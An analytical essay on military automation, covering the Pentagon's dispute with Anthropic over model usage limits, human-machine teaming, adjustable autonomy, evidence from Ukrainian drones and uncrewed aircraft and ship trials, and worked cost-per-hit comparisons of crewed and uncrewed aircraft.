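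The Pentagon's public case was partly about who makes the rules. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote on X that his department must have access to Anthropic's models "for every LAWFUL purpose", Breaking Defense reported. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, gave examples in a podcast interview, according to *Pentagon's Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic*, an Associated Press story in SecurityWeek. He described having 90 seconds to stop a Chinese hypersonic missile from space, and a laser that shoots down drones over a base full of sleeping soldiers. He said Anthropic offered exceptions for the missile and for a drone swarm, but that he could not predict every use over the next 20 years. Anthropic has disputed parts of his account.

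Michael's missile and laser examples are like Phalanx in that they are fast, defensive and aimed at objects. They support automation where it already exists, but don't show that a machine should search for targets by itself. Michael called the missile case low-risk because it takes place in space. The risk to bystanders may well be low, but the software could still fail. He told Pirate Wires that AI might have to distinguish warheads from decoys. Parnas doubted that anyone could write dependable software for that job when the enemy's decoys would be unknown until battle.

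Michael also feared that a guardrail or refusal might stop the software during a fight. He recalled thinking, "What if this software went down," according to Fortune (2026). He took this as a reason to reject a supplier's restrictions, but it is just as much a reason not to make soldiers' lives depend on a model that might refuse.

Horowitz, who helped write the Pentagon's policy, agreed with Anthropic that large language models are not ready for autonomous weapons. He said that, as far as he knew, the Pentagon wasn't trying to build any with them, and called the dispute needless. The two sides may therefore have disagreed less about the technology than it seemed. Test results could settle whether the models are ready, but Horowitz pointed out that it is hard to work out how to test them for this use.

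The government then designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that a California court struck down one designation in August as unconstitutional retaliation, while a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other 2–1 in September. The appeals court accepted that the way Anthropic trained Claude could constrain military operations, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026). Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case. Whatever the outcome, a supplier's refusal is a weak way to keep people in command. Google, OpenAI and xAI accepted the Pentagon's terms, Michael said, so the department had other suppliers.

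### Crewed leaders with uncrewed partners

In human-machine teaming, people and uncrewed platforms share a mission, and each handles the tasks it does better. A team over the strait might consist of one crewed aircraft and four uncrewed ones. The uncrewed aircraft fly ahead with their radars on, which makes them easy to find and likely to draw the first missiles. The crew stay further back and look at what the uncrewed aircraft have found. They notice that a contact is behaving oddly, send one aircraft for a closer look and decide whether to attack. If the situation changes, they can give the machines a new task without waiting for headquarters.

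Having the crew nearby also helps with communications, because a short, direct link between aircraft can be harder for an enemy to detect or jam than a satellite connection to another continent. Altmann and Sauer accept that a chain of such links can allow control without necessarily giving away a platform's position.

Lindsay considers teams of humans and machines the most realistic form of military automation. He includes in these teams the people who maintain the data, repair the software and decide what it should look for, as well as pilots with robotic escorts. The *Modern War Journal* (2026), published by the Modern War Institute at West Point, likewise recommends that American officers adopt new technology while keeping "disciplined command".

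Those who would replace crews see the crewed aircraft as the formation's weak point. It costs the most, and Browne and colleagues warned that shooting it down could disable the whole formation. An air force could find out how much the crew contribute by running the same exercise with and without them, against an enemy who jams and deceives. It should also remove the crewed aircraft halfway through some runs. If the uncrewed aircraft then did just as well, the case for keeping a crew on that kind of mission would be weak.

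### Adjustable autonomy

Planners can build platforms with several levels of human control instead of choosing one for all circumstances. In peacetime, the patrol aircraft would send pictures and wait for approval. In a crisis, its commander might let it shoot down only missiles aimed at it. In a major war, the commander could let it attack any missile boat in a closed area. Michael said the military was developing procedures for different levels of autonomy depending on the risk.

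However, risk and the seriousness of the war can support opposite decisions about how much freedom to give the machine. In a major war over a busy strait, holding fire has serious consequences, which favours more freedom. But the strait may also be full of merchant ships, which favours less. A scale that runs only from peace to war would not account for those ships.

This arrangement seems unlikely to last. A platform that offers the highest setting must be able to work without its operator. Once the military has built one, little keeps the operator in charge except policy and perhaps, as Altmann and Sauer note, a checkbox on a screen. Policy can change in response to rivals. Robert Work, then deputy defense secretary, said in 2016 that the United States would not delegate lethal authority to machines except where events moved faster than people could react. He then conceded that a rival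 "more willing to delegate authority to machines than we are" might force the country to reconsider.

Pentagon policy already shows signs of changing. According to The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons and the Pentagon's $55 Billion Bet on Future War*, Michael told a senator that the department's directive on autonomous weapons "absolutely needs updating", partly because of what adversaries could do and lessons from the war with Iran. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) says a January 2026 Pentagon memo on AI "apparently" removed the requirement for appropriate human judgment. That wording is tentative, and the 2023 directive itself contains the requirement.

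Commanders who raise a weapon's level of automation can lower it again. Navies have had an automatic mode on Phalanx for decades and don't leave it on all the time. This is encouraging but not conclusive, because a ship's captain gains almost nothing from automatic fire on a quiet day. The commander of a patrol aircraft that lost its control link every afternoon would be more tempted to leave the automatic mode on.

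Parnas's objection also applies to adjustable autonomy. If a military uses the highest setting only in a major war, its first real test will come when mistakes do the most harm and there is least time to fix them. Using it earlier, in smaller wars, would provide experience but would also make it routine. Altmann and Sauer suggest a treaty requiring every relevant weapon to keep a secure record of the data passing between it and its operators. Investigators could then check who or what had chosen a target, although only after the attack.

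An air force can switch off human approval of attacks in minutes, but it takes years to close flying schools, cancel the next crewed aircraft and lose experienced pilots. So a mixed force may be a stage on the way to machines that attack without approval, and still keep crewed aircraft for decades. If a major power fought a war at the highest autonomy setting and afterwards went back to approving each attack, adjustable autonomy would look fairly stable. If it kept that setting and also stopped ordering crewed successors to its current aircraft, the mixed force would have been a stage on the way to replacing crews as well.

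## Whether machines can fight without a crew or a data link

A platform with no crew and no working data link has to navigate, find and identify a target, decide whether to attack it, and cope with damage or unexpected events. Machines are much better at some of these tasks than others, and operating on land is harder for them than in the air or at sea.

Most of the combat evidence comes from Ukraine and concerns cheap single-use drones, not platforms. The evidence on reusable jets and ships comes mainly from trials, where the testers choose the weather, the target and the opponent.

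### Finding the way without satellites

Jamming can cut a drone off from both its operator and satellite navigation. A drone can still work out its position by matching its camera view to stored satellite images. *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study by Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, describes long-range Ukrainian drones that use this method to cross a belt of Russian jamming about 60 kilometres wide.

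People plan much of the mission before take-off. They usually set more than 1,000 waypoints to route the drone around air defences. An operator of the Lyutyi, a drone that Ukraine uses against oil refineries, told Bondar that he received a 15-to-20-page plan describing the mission minute by minute. Operators also flew most of the Lyutyi's final approach by hand.

The V-BAT, a reusable reconnaissance drone made by the American company Shield AI, has done something similar. In 2024 the company tested it on a Ukrainian range while seven powerful jammers ran at once. Ukrainian forces then launched one about 40 kilometres behind the front and flew it another 95 kilometres into contested territory, where it located a battery of Buk air-defence missiles and sent back the coordinates for a successful rocket strike. The account relies heavily on the manufacturer, but it suggests that an uncrewed platform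 can navigate and search under heavy jamming. The V-BAT still had to transmit the coordinates, and other people and weapons carried out the attack.

Bad weather can disrupt this kind of navigation. The Kyiv Independent's *AI drones in Ukraine* describes a test in which light rain blurred a small attack drone's camera, sending the drone off course for about 20 minutes before it recovered and found the target car.

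Navigating without a crew is easier for ships in open water, where there is little to hit and radar shows most of it, than for ground vehicles, which have to deal with craters, mud, wire and rubble. In December 2026, a Ukrainian drone brigade and the manufacturer Tencore tested in combat software that lets a ground robot navigate by itself. The headline of Militarnyi's *Achilles Fighters Test AI KIT in Combat* (2026) called it the world's first AI-controlled mission of its kind. By then, Ukrainian aircraft had been navigating by themselves over Russia for well over a year.

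### How a drone finishes an attack after jamming

The most common Ukrainian attack drones are small first-person-view drones, or FPVs, which a pilot flies through goggles that show the view from the nose camera. Russian troops protect valuable vehicles with portable jammers that work within 200 to 300 metres. A drone flying at 100 kilometres per hour crosses 300 metres in about 11 seconds, and terminal guidance exists to fly it through those seconds. CSIS describes how this works in a widely used system called VGI-9:

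1. Before the flight, the operator enters a code to turn on the targeting function, so that an enemy who captures the drone can't use it.
2. The pilot flies towards the target area by video. If jamming interrupts the link on the way, a cruise mode holds the drone's height, speed and direction until it comes out the other side.
3. The pilot searches for a target, recognises it and locks the software onto it, ideally from beyond the range of the jammer protecting it.
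4. The software tracks the target in the camera picture and steers towards it. In a similar product from a company called The Fourth Law, one algorithm follows the target while another handles the flying.
5. If the link still works, the pilot can make small corrections. If it doesn't, the drone continues its dive without them.

Simple targeting systems lock onto a patch of pixels and can lose it when a truck drives into shadow. Newer ones recognise the vehicle and pick it up again when it comes out. Even so, VGI-9 can usually hit a tank but can't reliably hit its thinnest armour.

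Steps 2 and 3 contain most of what a crew would do. A person gets the drone to the right area, finds and identifies a target, and decides to destroy it. The software then only follows that target. If the target is a truck, the software won't detect that it is carrying prisoners, and it won't look for another target if the truck has already burned out. Terminal guidance also fails if jamming covers such a wide area that the pilot never gets a clear picture to lock onto. A fully automated patrol aircraft would have to do the pilot's work itself, several times over a flight lasting hours, and then return to base.

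### Where the hit rates come from

Accounts of the war often repeat the claim that AI guidance raises a drone's chance of hitting its target from 10–20% to 70–80%. Both ranges come from the CSIS study, for which Bondar interviewed Ukrainian officers and manufacturers but did not run a trial or count strikes. Bondar reported that several interviewees from different organisations "agreed that these figures are correct". The study also gives a hit rate of 30–50% for highly skilled pilots without AI guidance, so the improvement depends heavily on the pilot's skill. It describes the gain as three to four times, which fits the ranges only if the unassisted rate is about 20%.

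The 80% figure is older than the study and began as a prediction. In July 2024 Max Makarchuk, the AI lead at Brave1, a Ukrainian government programme that supports defence companies, told Reuters that most FPV units hit their targets 30–50% of the time, and new pilots as little as 10%. In NDTV's version of the story, he predicted that AI-operated drones could reach around 80%. A later Reuters story in The Christian Science Monitor repeated the prediction without naming him. Bondar's interviewees may have been reporting new measurements or repeating what the industry already expected.

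Others repeated the figures with more confidence. Breaking Defense (2025) combined them with Ukraine's hope of buying about a million AI-assisted drones and forecast "easily a twelve-fold increase in killing power". But if half of a fixed number of drones became four times as likely to hit, total hits would be only 2.5 times as high.

Yaroslav Azhnyuk, the founder of The Fourth Law, told the Kyiv Independent that one brigade's hit rate had gone from 20% to 80% with his products. He called these results preliminary, and they don't provide much independent support because he sells the system and was also one of Bondar's interviewees. A National Guard drone commander said, in Euromaidan Press's summary of a *Forbes* article, that his unit's tests had been inconclusive because the target had to stand out clearly from its background. He also thought that a skilled pilot with well-prepared equipment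 could reach 80% without AI.

The most detailed count from a pilot is in *I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck* (Jajcay, 2025). Jakub Jajcay, a former Slovak officer, spent six months on a Ukrainian FPV team and found that in 43% of its sorties the drone hit the intended target and exploded. The rate fell to between 20% and 30% when he included missions the team had to refuse because of weather, faults or interference. The rate depends heavily on the choice of denominator, and CSIS gives none for its figures.

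Jajcay's record also allows a rough check on the 80%. Enemy jamming brought down 31% of his team's sorties. If terminal guidance had turned all of those into hits, the team's hit rate would have risen from 43% to 74%. Friendly jammers and interference from other drones stopped at least another 6%, and turning those into hits too would bring the rate to about 80%. Guidance might also correct some pilots' mistakes, but it can't fix a warhead that fails to explode, which happened in about 10% of sorties. So 80% is possible, but only if the software guides nearly every drone that loses its signal to a hit, and it would be less than double the team's actual rate. Most of the team's targets had already been hit by another weapon, so its results may not apply to an undamaged tank on the move.

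Ukraine's defence ministry and Brave1 ran a more formal test in 2026. According to Censor.NET's *Ministry of Defense and Brave1 tested AI-guided drones*, seven companies each had up to three attempts. A drone had to fly two kilometres, lock onto a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away and hit it with the pilot's hands off the controls. Six companies achieved the two hits needed to pass.

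With so few attempts, the result is compatible with a wide range of hit rates. If a drone hits with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, it passes with probability 3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³. A drone that hits half the time would pass 50% of the time, and one that hits 80% of the time would pass about 90% of the time. If all seven designs had a true hit rate of 60%, six or more would pass in almost a quarter of such tests. The ministry's announcement doesn't mention jamming. It also doesn't mention a comparison with unassisted pilots, so it can't show how much the guidance improves on them.

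Terminal guidance probably helps, especially for inexperienced pilots under heavy jamming. One pilot told Reuters' *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (2025) that his team could not have hit what appeared to be a tank 20 kilometres away without the guidance. To measure the benefit, an army could switch the guidance on for a random half of its sorties and count every launch, including the failures.

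### Keeping the operator on a cable

An army can also deal with jamming by replacing the radio link with a cable. A fibre-optic drone unwinds a thin glass cable as it flies, which carries video to the pilot and commands to the drone. Jammers can't interrupt it, and drone teams no longer have to share a few crowded frequencies. The battery also lasts longer without a radio transmitter to power, so a drone can land beside a road and wait hours for a vehicle. The pilot can see the target and change course until impact, which terminal guidance doesn't allow once the radio link is lost.

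Jajcay, who did not fly these drones himself, reported that several operators he knew resisted using them. The cable catches on obstacles, and a drone that circles or doubles back can tangle it. In 2025 a drone with ten kilometres of cable also cost about twice as much as a radio-controlled one.

The drawbacks of fibre-optic cable matter less for a short-range munition than for a platform. Navies have steered torpedoes by wire for decades, but a patrol aircraft that circles a strait all night can't trail a cable. Fibre optics therefore weaken the argument that jamming compels armies to automate at the front line, but the argument mostly holds for long-range aircraft and ships.

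### Searching for a target alone

Some Ukrainian drones may already go beyond terminal guidance. The Hornet is a munition that flies more than 100 miles to attack supply vehicles. Nick Brown of the defence publisher Janes said that Ukraine can launch hundreds towards a rough area and use AI to direct them onto military targets "as they find them" (Teslova, 2026, *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines*). If nobody approves the individual targets, the Hornet is an autonomous weapon under the American definition.

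Dmytro Zhluktenko, an analyst with a Ukrainian drone regiment, described the Hornet differently. In a Business Insider interview relayed by Dnes.bg's *Украинските дронове вече сами довеждат атаката до край след загуба на сигнал*, he said that it communicates with its operator through a Starlink satellite terminal and uses target lock when steep dives break the connection. Both accounts could be accurate if the software finds likely targets and a person chooses among them. Records of who or what selected each target would show whether this is how it works.

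CSIS reports that Ukrainian software can recognise targets about one kilometre away on average in combat, up from 300 metres, and two kilometres away in good conditions. But Bondar told the Kyiv Independent that the software couldn't distinguish a Russian soldier from a Ukrainian one, or a soldier from a civilian. Such software is less likely to hit civilians by mistake on a supply road deep behind the front, where most trucks are military, than in a town.

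Enemies also adapt to designs that work. IEEE Spectrum's *How Ukraine's Killer Drones Are Beating Russian Jamming* describes an Estonian team whose carefully tuned drone became obsolete in three months. CSIS says developers have to keep retraining recognition software as the enemy changes its decoys and camouflage. This supports Lindsay's expectation that automated weapons would need many people to maintain them.

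Much of Ukraine's drone force still depends on data links. In November 2026, speed restrictions on Starshield, the military version of Starlink, disrupted crews and drones that intercept Russian attack drones. After three days, every mission using the service had reportedly failed (Kryzhanivska 2026, *Ukraine Drone Brief*). The restrictions would have mattered much less if these systems had been able to fight on their own. Scharre told 80,000 Hours that the drones in Ukraine are mostly remotely controlled and don't yet work together as a swarm.

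### Dogfights and missile shots

The best-known test of AI in a real fighter used the X-62A, a modified F-16. The test was part of a programme by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, that began in simulators, where software won all five of its fights against human pilots. Defense News' *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI flown fighter jet* (2024) notes, however, that the developers had not yet trained the software to follow safety rules. The simulator also gave the software its opponent's exact position, which a real pilot has to work out.

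DARPA (2023) acknowledged that when the software first flew the real aircraft, against simulated opponents, it performed differently in some ways than it had in simulations. Later in 2023, the X-62A fought a crewed F-16 at close range. The Aviationist's *AI Flew X-62 VISTA During Simulated Dogfight Against Manned F-16* (2024) reports that safety pilots were aboard throughout, and AVweb's *DARPA Teaches AI How To Dogfight* reports that they never had to take over. The air force did not disclose who won.

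The trials provide good evidence that software can manoeuvre safely near another aircraft, but no evidence for Byrnes's prediction that it can beat a trained pilot in the air. According to Edwards Air Force Base, the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 flights. That is fast for a test programme, but Parnas objected that a war might leave no time for such repairs.

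Fighters rarely need to dogfight if they can fire from long range. In May and June 2025, the Swedish manufacturer Saab and the German defence company Helsing let Helsing's Centaur software fly a Gripen E fighter in practice engagements beyond visual range. On the third flight, its opponent was a real Gripen D. The companies said Centaur manoeuvred the aircraft and signalled when the pilot should fire. A safety pilot sat in the cockpit, and nobody launched a missile.

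Collaborative combat aircraft have no cockpit, and several have now fired weapons. FlightGlobal's *From Avalon to Dubai, CCAs steal the spotlight* reports that Turkey's Kizilelma shot down an airborne target on 28 November 2025, ten days before Boeing's MQ-28 Ghost Bat destroyed a target drone in Australia. The Australian test relied on two crewed aircraft. A Super Hornet detected and tracked the target and shared the data. The MQ-28 then moved into position, received authorisation through an E-7A radar aircraft and fired, according to OKDIARIO's *Boeing's MQ-28 Ghost Bat made its first appearance at Farnborough*.

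The American tests were less demanding of the missile. In July 2026 Anduril's YFQ-44A launched an AIM-120 at a "digital target", which existed only as data. An air force spokesperson told Stassis (2026), in *Air Force completes first-ever CCA live-fire test with Anduril YFQ-44A*, that the missile was inert. New Atlas' *US Air Force makes its first wingman drone missile launch* reports that the software located the target, locked on and calculated the interception, and a person on the ground gave the order to fire. General Atomics' YFQ-42A made a similar shot from an internal weapons bay that November, also at a digital target, according to Indian Defense News' *Collaborative Combat Aircraft History* (2026). A digital target can test the chain of commands and the release of the missile, but not whether the aircraft's sensors would find a real enemy who was hiding or jamming them.

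New Atlas says a human gave the order because an American protocol forbids autonomous weapon release, but Directive 3000.09 contains no such general ban. The air force's own announcement, DVIDS's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* (2026), presents human control of every release as a principle of this programme. Because a person made the decision each time, the American tests provide no evidence about how well the software would have made it.

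They also depended on people on the ground. During a 2026 Pacific exercise, a crewed transport aircraft delivered fuel to an MQ-28 at a dispersed airfield. Portfolio's *Megtörtént a nagy áttörés az amerikai teszten* (2026), a Hungarian report on the MQ-28's first bomb drop, says that if each aircraft needs its own full-time supervisor, the work has only moved from the cockpit to the control station. Faults can also ground the aircraft. The YFQ-42A's test flights stopped for a month after one crashed in California, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *US Air Force : le drone Fury d'Anduril tire pour la première fois* (2026).

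### Ships with nobody to fix them

In February 2024 Ukraine sank two Russian warships, the missile corvette *Ivanovets* and the landing ship *Tsezar Kunikov*, with uncrewed Magura V5 boats packed with explosives. Operators steered the boats by satellite link, using onboard cameras. Those boats were single-use weapons, but Ukraine has also fitted some Maguras with anti-aircraft missiles, and these can fire and return. Ukraine's military intelligence service said one of them shot down a Russian helicopter on 31 December 2024. A navy can therefore fight without sailors aboard, at least in coastal waters, but these attacks still relied on operators and a working link.

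Longer voyages test whether the machinery can last. In 2019 a small research drone from the American company Saildrone sailed around Antarctica in 196 days with nobody aboard, but it was powered by wind and didn't need an engine to move. Leidos, which built the US Navy's experimental *Sea Hunter*, announced the same year that the ship had sailed from San Diego to Hawaii and back without a resident crew. People from an escort vessel boarded briefly to check its electrical and propulsion systems.

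The *Mayflower Autonomous Ship*, a 15-metre research boat that IBM helped to develop, had more trouble. A mechanical fault ended its first attempt to cross the Atlantic in 2021. On its second attempt the next year, generator problems forced it to divert to the Azores and then to Halifax in Canada. The navigation software did not cause either diversion. A marine engineer aboard might have fixed the faults at sea.

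DARPA's *Defiant*, a 55-metre ship launched in 2025, was built without bunks, a galley or corridors for a crew. Its designers expected parts to fail on long voyages, so the ship carries spare capacity and can keep going with reduced performance until it reaches port. They also kept it simple enough for small commercial yards to service. Spare capacity may work well for breakdowns, which engineers can predict from experience. Battle damage is harder to plan for, and a crew can respond to it by fighting fires, patching holes and rerouting power in ways nobody arranged beforehand. A navy has less need for a ship to survive such damage if it can replace the ship cheaply.

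On a voyage like *Sea Hunter*'s, the software mainly has to avoid other vessels. It doesn't have to decide which of them are hostile, as it would on a months-long patrol, where a ship might meet thousands.

### Robots on the ground

In December 2024 Ukrainian forces attacked Russian positions near Lyptsi, a village north of Kharkiv, without sending any infantry. They used dozens of ground robots and FPV drones, all operated remotely by people. The robots cleared mines and fired machine guns, the drones attacked from above, and the surviving robots returned to Ukrainian lines. CSIS calls the attack the first fully unmanned operation and says it destroyed the Russian positions.

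The 3rd Separate Assault Brigade reported another success in July 2025, saying its drones and ground robots had made Russian soldiers surrender without an infantry assault. These operations spared the attackers the most dangerous part of the work, but they provide much less evidence that robots can hold a position for weeks, search cellars or guard prisoners.

Russia's Uran-9 shows how a remotely operated vehicle can fail when it loses its data link. Russia tried the tracked robot, which weighs about ten tonnes and carries a 30-millimetre cannon and anti-tank missiles, in Syria in 2018. A specialist from a Russian defence ministry research institute described the results at a conference that year. Among buildings, the operators could control it from only 300 to 500 metres away, instead of several kilometres. They lost control 17 times for up to a minute, and twice for up to an hour and a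 half. The cannon also fired late or failed, the running gear broke down, and the robot couldn't shoot accurately while moving.

Ukraine's later successes suggest that some of these problems had solutions, since drones overhead can give the operators of cheap robots a wider view than one large vehicle's own cameras can. But those successes don't show that software could replace the operators. CSIS found that Ukrainian companies had barely begun to automate ground navigation, which helps explain why a robot that could drive itself in combat was still news in December 2026. A robot stuck in a ditch also needs someone to pull it out, often under fire, while an aircraft with a minor fault may still get home.

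### What works in each domain

| Domain | Shown in combat | Shown only in trials | Still needs people |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Air** | Following a planned route without GPS; finishing an attack on a target that a person chose; possibly searching an area for vehicles, though accounts of the Hornet differ | Software flying fighters in practice combat with a safety pilot aboard; uncrewed jets firing missiles | Planning routes, choosing or approving most targets, launching, refuelling, rearming, repairing aircraft and retraining software |
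| **Sea** | Remotely operated boats sinking warships and firing at aircraft | Long voyages with no resident crew, some with visits or diversions for maintenance | Choosing targets, repairing engines and generators, controlling battle damage, refuelling and rearming |
| **Land** | Remotely operated assaults without infantry; early use of self-navigation | Little that goes further than the combat uses | Driving over difficult ground, choosing targets, recovering stuck vehicles, loading weapons, making repairs and holding captured positions |

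## What it costs to fight with and without crews

Most drones cost far less to buy than crewed aircraft, which is the simplest reason to expect machines to replace crews. Noahpinion's *The future of war is the future of society* predicts that crewed vehicles will become obsolete because of "their sheer expense". A full comparison must also count how many weapons an aircraft carries, how many of them hit, how often the aircraft fails to return, and what it costs to keep flying. The United States has more than 800 F-35 fighters and plans to buy about 1,700 more. GAO, which audits federal spending for Congress, cites an estimate of $1.6 trillion for sustaining the American fleet over its lifetime, or about $640 million per aircraft, around seven times the price of a new one.

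### Cost per hit

A better comparison is what a military pays for each weapon that hits its target. For one sortie, meaning one flight by one aircraft:

**cost per hit = (*o* + *qC*) / (*wr*)**

Here *o* is the operating cost of the sortie, *q* is the chance of losing the aircraft, *C* is the cost of replacing it and any crew, *w* is the number of weapons it carries, and *r* is the share that hit. The term *qC* is the average cost of losses per sortie. An air force that loses a $100 million aircraft once in every hundred sorties in effect pays $1 million per sortie for losses.

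All the figures in this example are invented:

| | Crewed | Uncrewed |
|---|---|---|
| Operating cost per sortie (*o*) | $0.2m | $0.1m |
| Replacement cost (*C*) | $100m | $25m |
| Weapons carried (*w*) | 4 | 2 |
| Share that hit (*r*) | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Hits per sortie (*wr*) | 3.2 | 1.2 |
| Cost per hit if *q* is 0.1% | $94,000 | $104,000 |
| Cost per hit if *q* is 0.2% | $125,000 | $125,000 |
| Cost per hit if *q* is 1% | $375,000 | $292,000 |

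If the air force loses both types at the same rate, the uncrewed aircraft becomes cheaper once that rate exceeds 0.2%, or one loss in every 500 sorties. Below that, the crewed aircraft's extra hits outweigh its higher costs.

Assuming equal loss rates favours the uncrewed aircraft, though, because commanders would probably send it into more danger and it may have weaker defences. The crewed aircraft costs four times as much to replace, but the uncrewed one scores only three-eighths as many hits per sortie. If the uncrewed aircraft's loss rate is at least 1.5 times the crewed one's (4 × 3/8), the uncrewed aircraft never becomes cheaper, however dangerous the war.

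The formula also leaves out the price of the weapons. If both aircraft fire $1 million missiles, the crewed one uses $1.25 million of missiles per hit and the uncrewed one $1.67 million. With equal loss rates, the break-even point then rises from 0.2% to 4.2%, which makes the less accurate uncrewed aircraft a poor choice for carrying expensive missiles. With $30,000 rockets, the break-even point rises only to about 0.3%.

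### Losses over Iran

The war with Iran that began in February 2026 gives a rough idea of real loss rates. The main public count is the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026). Its May edition listed 42 American aircraft lost or damaged, based on open sources rather than classified damage assessments, according to Air Force Times' *Congressional report tallies 42 US aircraft lost or damaged* (2026). The Yeshiva World's *Billions in Losses* reports that 25 of the 34 aircraft counted as destroyed were uncrewed. American forces flew more than 13,000 sorties in the first 39 days, according to beSpacific's *Report Details Loss or Damage of 42 U.S. Aircraft*.

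Together these figures suggest an overall loss rate of about 0.26% per sortie, but they don't include the number of uncrewed sorties. Uncrewed aircraft would have had to fly about 65% of all sorties to keep their loss rate below the threshold of 1.5 times the crewed rate. That seems unlikely in such a large air campaign, so their loss rate was probably well above the threshold.

Most of them were MQ-9 Reapers, remotely operated drones whose losses are a poor guide to how a modern uncrewed fighter would fare. The Reaper flies at about 300 miles per hour and was designed for places with little air defence (WDEF, *U.S. military has lost 2 more MQ-9 Reaper drones*). It can also stay airborne for more than a day, so a single sortie may expose it to enemy fire for far longer than a fighter's would. Cranny-Evans (2026), in *Operation Epic Fury*, argues that the losses partly reflect how heavily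 the United States used Reapers over Iran, and cites a report that Iran destroyed some on the ground. Comparing losses per hour flown over defended territory would be fairer, but nobody appears to have published such a comparison.

The Reaper losses also show why *C* should be the replacement cost, not the original price, since commanders can't treat an aircraft as expendable if they can't replace it during the war. By May the air force had about 135 Reapers left, against a stated minimum of 189, according to Defence Industry Europe's *U.S. Air Force MQ-9 Reaper fleet falls below operational minimum*. TWZ's *USAF Scrambling To Buy What Few MQ-9 Reapers It Can Find* describes the air force's plan to buy unused ones from the manufacturer. Defence24's *US MQ-9 Reaper losses* relays a *Washington Post* count of as many as 45 lost by August, and values them at up to $50 million each.

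### What the new aircraft cost

In June 2026 the US Air Force ordered its first collaborative combat aircraft, and it wants at least 150 by the end of the decade. The exact price is secret. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Selects Both General Atomics and Anduril for CCA Production* reports that Colonel Timothy Helfrich, who runs the air force's fighter purchases, said the service was meeting or beating its goal of a third of an F-35's price, or "roughly less than $30 million per tail". Shephard Media's *June drone digest* (2026) gives an estimate of $4.5 billion for the 150 aircraft, but that figure is based on the original target price, so it doesn't confirm Helfrich's claim.

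Budget documents give a second way to estimate the price. The US Air Force asked for $996.5 million to buy its first CCA drones in fiscal 2027. In DefenseScoop's *Air Force wants almost $1B to buy first CCA drones in 2027* (2026), defence budget analyst Travis Sharp says this would pay for around 30 aircraft, since early units usually cost more than later ones. That works out at about $33 million each. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Wants Nearly $1 Billion to Start Buying CCAs in 2027* calculates that the request would buy about 40 if the price fell below $25 million, but notes that the money also covers initial spare parts.

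Mixing the two kinds of figure can make the saving look much larger than it is. The air force budget summary *Budget request directs $338.8 billion to DAF*, published by Hanscom Air Force Base, lists $7.4 billion for 38 F-35s, or $195 million each. That is more than six times the $30 million figure for an uncrewed aircraft, but the gap in aircraft price is about three to one.

An F-35 normally carries four air-to-air missiles internally, and the air force expects the first collaborative combat aircraft to carry about two. The uncrewed jet has half the missiles at a third of the price, which gives the same result as the invented example. If both aircraft's missiles hit equally often, the uncrewed jet can save money only if its loss rate is below 1.5 times the F-35's. It may exceed that limit because stealth makes an F-35 hard to shoot down, but nobody will know until both have fought.

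### Pilots and ground staff

Training a pilot is expensive, but it is a small part of the cost of losing a fighter. In 2019 Michael Mattock and colleagues at RAND, a research organisation that works for the air force, estimated that training a newly qualified fighter pilot cost $5.6 million for the F-16 and $10.9 million for the F-22. If the $100 million in the example includes $10 million for the pilot, and the pilot dies whenever the aircraft is lost, leaving out that $10 million would lower the threshold only from 1.5 to 1.35. The time matters more than the money, because a pilot needs about five years of training and experience to lead others in combat. The calculation also leaves out the value of the pilot's life, which most governments would put far above the cost of training.

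Uncrewed aircraft still need many people on the ground. The *Los Angeles Times* reported in 2011 that the US Air Force needed at least 168 people to keep one Predator, the Reaper's smaller predecessor, in the air for 24 hours, but fewer than 100 for an F-16 mission. The comparison slightly exaggerates the Predator's extra staffing, because an F-16 mission lasts only a few hours and many of the Predator's staff studied its video, which a crewed surveillance aircraft would also require. Full automation would first remove the jobs of flying the aircraft and working its cameras, which only a minority of the staff did. Mechanics, armourers and analysts would remain unless other software replaced them.

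Lower staffing costs matter most when few aircraft are being shot down. In the invented example, operating costs make up 80% of the uncrewed aircraft's cost per hit when *q* is 0.1%, but less than 30% when *q* is 1%. Halving the uncrewed aircraft's operating cost would make it cheaper than the crewed aircraft whenever the two have the same loss rate. The largest saving might come in peacetime, which the formula doesn't include. Keeping some automated aircraft in storage, as Byrnes suggested, would cut the cost of fuel and maintenance as well as training.

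Armed forces might not keep these savings. Vardiman, a US Navy officer writing for the Atlantic Council, argued that automation that saves manpower "won't necessarily lower the military budget" but would improve readiness. The Pentagon also expects to need its own specialists for uncrewed forces. A November 2026 memo on its planned Autonomous Warfare Command set a deadline for directing the services on robotics careers, according to Vincent (2026) in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*.

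### Whether cheap designs stay cheap

An attritable aircraft is built for repeated use but is cheap enough that commanders can accept losing it. Sceptics argue that such aircraft don't stay cheap, because planners ask for more range, then stealth to survive at that range, then better sensors to make the longer missions worthwhile, until the aircraft is too valuable to risk.

The Predator and the Reaper give this objection some support. Air Force fact sheets list a set of four Predators with control equipment at $20 million in 2009 dollars, and a similar set of four Reapers at $56.5 million in 2011 dollars. A Reaper can now carry eight Hellfire missiles, four times the Predator's two, for nearly three times the price, so it may cost less per hit even though each loss costs more.

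Extra spending on survival can also pay for itself, because the cost of losses per sortie is *q* multiplied by *C*. If stealth doubles the price of an aircraft and cuts its loss rate by two-thirds, that cost falls by a third. If stealth cuts the loss rate by only a third, the cost rises by a third. In the invented example, once the uncrewed aircraft costs $37.5 million to replace, it has no advantage when both aircraft have the same loss rate, whatever that rate is, unless the extra money buys more weapons, better aim or fewer losses.

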